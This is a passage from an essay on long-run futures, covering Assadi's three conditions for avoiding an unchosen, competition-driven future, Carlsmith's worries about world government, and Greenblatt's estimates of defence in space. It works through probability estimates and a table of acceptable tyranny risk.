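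Great powers would find this harder, partly because a promise may not bind the side that gains from it. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and settle by giving it 60% of the disputed land. That country is now stronger and may demand more. Countries might guard against this by depositing large sums that they would lose if they broke the treaty. They might also build machines together to enforce it, but the machines could be rigged. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a real weapon.

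The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let people live as they liked without falling under their competitors' control. Farmers displaced foragers on the continents, but the foragers of the Andaman Islands were safe from them until ships could reach the islands. Distance might protect future civilizations in the same way. They might still have to compete hard until they reached safety, and Assadi notes that this would require people willing to give up a great deal now for the sake of a distant future.

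If a future that nobody chose is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no numbers of his own. If each condition has a one-half chance of failing, given that the previous ones failed, the chance that all three fail is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. This is a lower bound because a world government or a treaty could exist and still not control the future. To get the figure below 1%, someone would need to be about 79% confident that each condition holds, given that the previous ones failed.

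The three conditions may tend to fail together. If technology made it easier to deceive rivals, it would be harder both to form a world government and to make treaties. If the chance of coordination failing without a world government were 80% instead of 50%, the result would rise to 20%. The calculation also ignores the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems first. A 20% chance of that would lower the 12.5% to 10%.

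None of this estimates how likely pure replicators are. Assadi's definition of an unchosen future doesn't assume that it is bad, and competition could lead to one in which people still love music and one another. To get the probability of a replicator future, we would have to multiply again by the chance that competition strips away everything except copying, and the arguments about patience and strategy stealing suggest that this chance may be well below 1.

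Assadi also doubts that effort would help much. He measures tractability as the probability of an unchosen future if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, decisions to stop competition will probably fail too. But he thinks new technology might let people coordinate in ways their ancestors couldn't.

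### What control could do

A singleton, meaning a single power with no rivals, could prevent a replicator future, but it could also produce some of the worse futures. If one state among many adopts a disastrous policy, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, or its neighbours' success may inspire reform. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it.

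Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive. Its rulers could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is much easier than working out which changes would threaten them. Assadi therefore thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising than a world government.

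Carlsmith shares these fears. He expects that constraining competition might involve banning some kinds of agent, or limiting reproduction, technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He says people who support more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get an oppressive or just incompetent one. A world government might stop anyone from trying a better way of doing things, like a guild protecting its members from newcomers.

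He also doubts that full control is possible. Selection acts on companies, ideas and habits as well as on individuals, and it isn't clear what it would mean to stop all of it. Even so, he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint, at least on agents with locust-like values. One listener suggested banning only the locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but thought we would first need to check the other ways good agents could be at a disadvantage.

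People might also want control to stop anyone from creating minds in order to torture them, or from using a technology that could destroy everything. If we need a power that can prevent those things anyway, having it restrain replicators as well might add little to the risk of tyranny. But a rule against torture would be much easier to define than a rule against valuing growth too much, so enforcing the second might require far more intrusion into people's minds.

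### Whether space is easier to defend

The case for control is weaker if good civilizations can protect themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Greenblatt is about 80% confident that defenders will have the advantage in space, but still wants serious precautions until we know, and afterward if attackers turn out to have the advantage.

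He reasons, in the discussion below the talk's transcript, that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly. Whoever gets to a star first could use a small part of its resources for defence, and an attacker would have to send far more to win. He also gives reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge incoming weapons, so their owners would have to choose between efficiency and safety. Attackers might also set off destructive chain reactions, such as exploding stars.

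The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything there. Greenblatt guesses there is a 40% chance that it can be caused deliberately. He doesn't count this as an attacker's advantage, because causing it gains nobody any resources. But if it is possible, a tiny group anywhere could wipe out even civilizations with perfect defences against invasion, and preventing that might require policing every group capable of causing it.

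Defences would protect bad societies as well as good ones. Another commenter on the transcript pointed out that if defenders have the advantage, nobody could fight a just war to free the victims of a cruel regime on a distant star. Suppose 99% of the stars belong to societies that produce value at 1,000 per star, while sadists own the other 1% and produce suffering at −1,000 per star. The average is 990 − 10 = 980, so someone who weighs suffering and joy equally loses only 2% of the value possible if every star produced 1,000. Someone who weighs suffering 100 times as heavily as joy gets 990 − 1,000 = −10, and would prefer an empty universe. For her, a universe where stars are easy to defend might need more control before anyone settles it.

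### How much tyranny to risk

These numbers can be combined to give a rough price for control. Suppose that doing nothing loses 20% of the future's value, and that a world government would prevent the whole loss but might become a permanent tyranny. Creating it is worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny is below

0.2 / (1 − *v*)

where *v* is what the tyranny would be worth as a fraction of the best future.

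| What the tyranny would be like | *v* | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Oppressive, but with many good lives | 0.1 | 22% |
| No better than an empty universe | 0 | 20% |
| As bad as the best future is good | −1 | 10% |
| Cruel, with suffering given ten times the weight | −10 | 2% |

The table favors control, because it assumes that the world government always works unless it becomes a tyranny. If the government prevented only half of the loss, the limit in the second row would fall from 20% to about 11%. The table also treats Greenblatt's estimate as exact, although he offered it as a rough guess. But it shows why the ranking of bad futures matters. Someone who expects a failed world government to be merely stagnant can accept more than ten times as much risk as someone who fears a cruel one.

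A temporary delay in settling space might be less dangerous than permanent control. People could use the time to find out whether defenders have the advantage, whether vacuum decay is possible, and whether they can build colonists whose values last. One commenter on the transcript worried that launching a probe may be irreversible, so waiting keeps options open. But a delay works only if everyone who could launch a probe agrees to it. They would also need a body to detect launches and stop anyone who cheated, and a way to make sure that body gave up its power when the delay ended.
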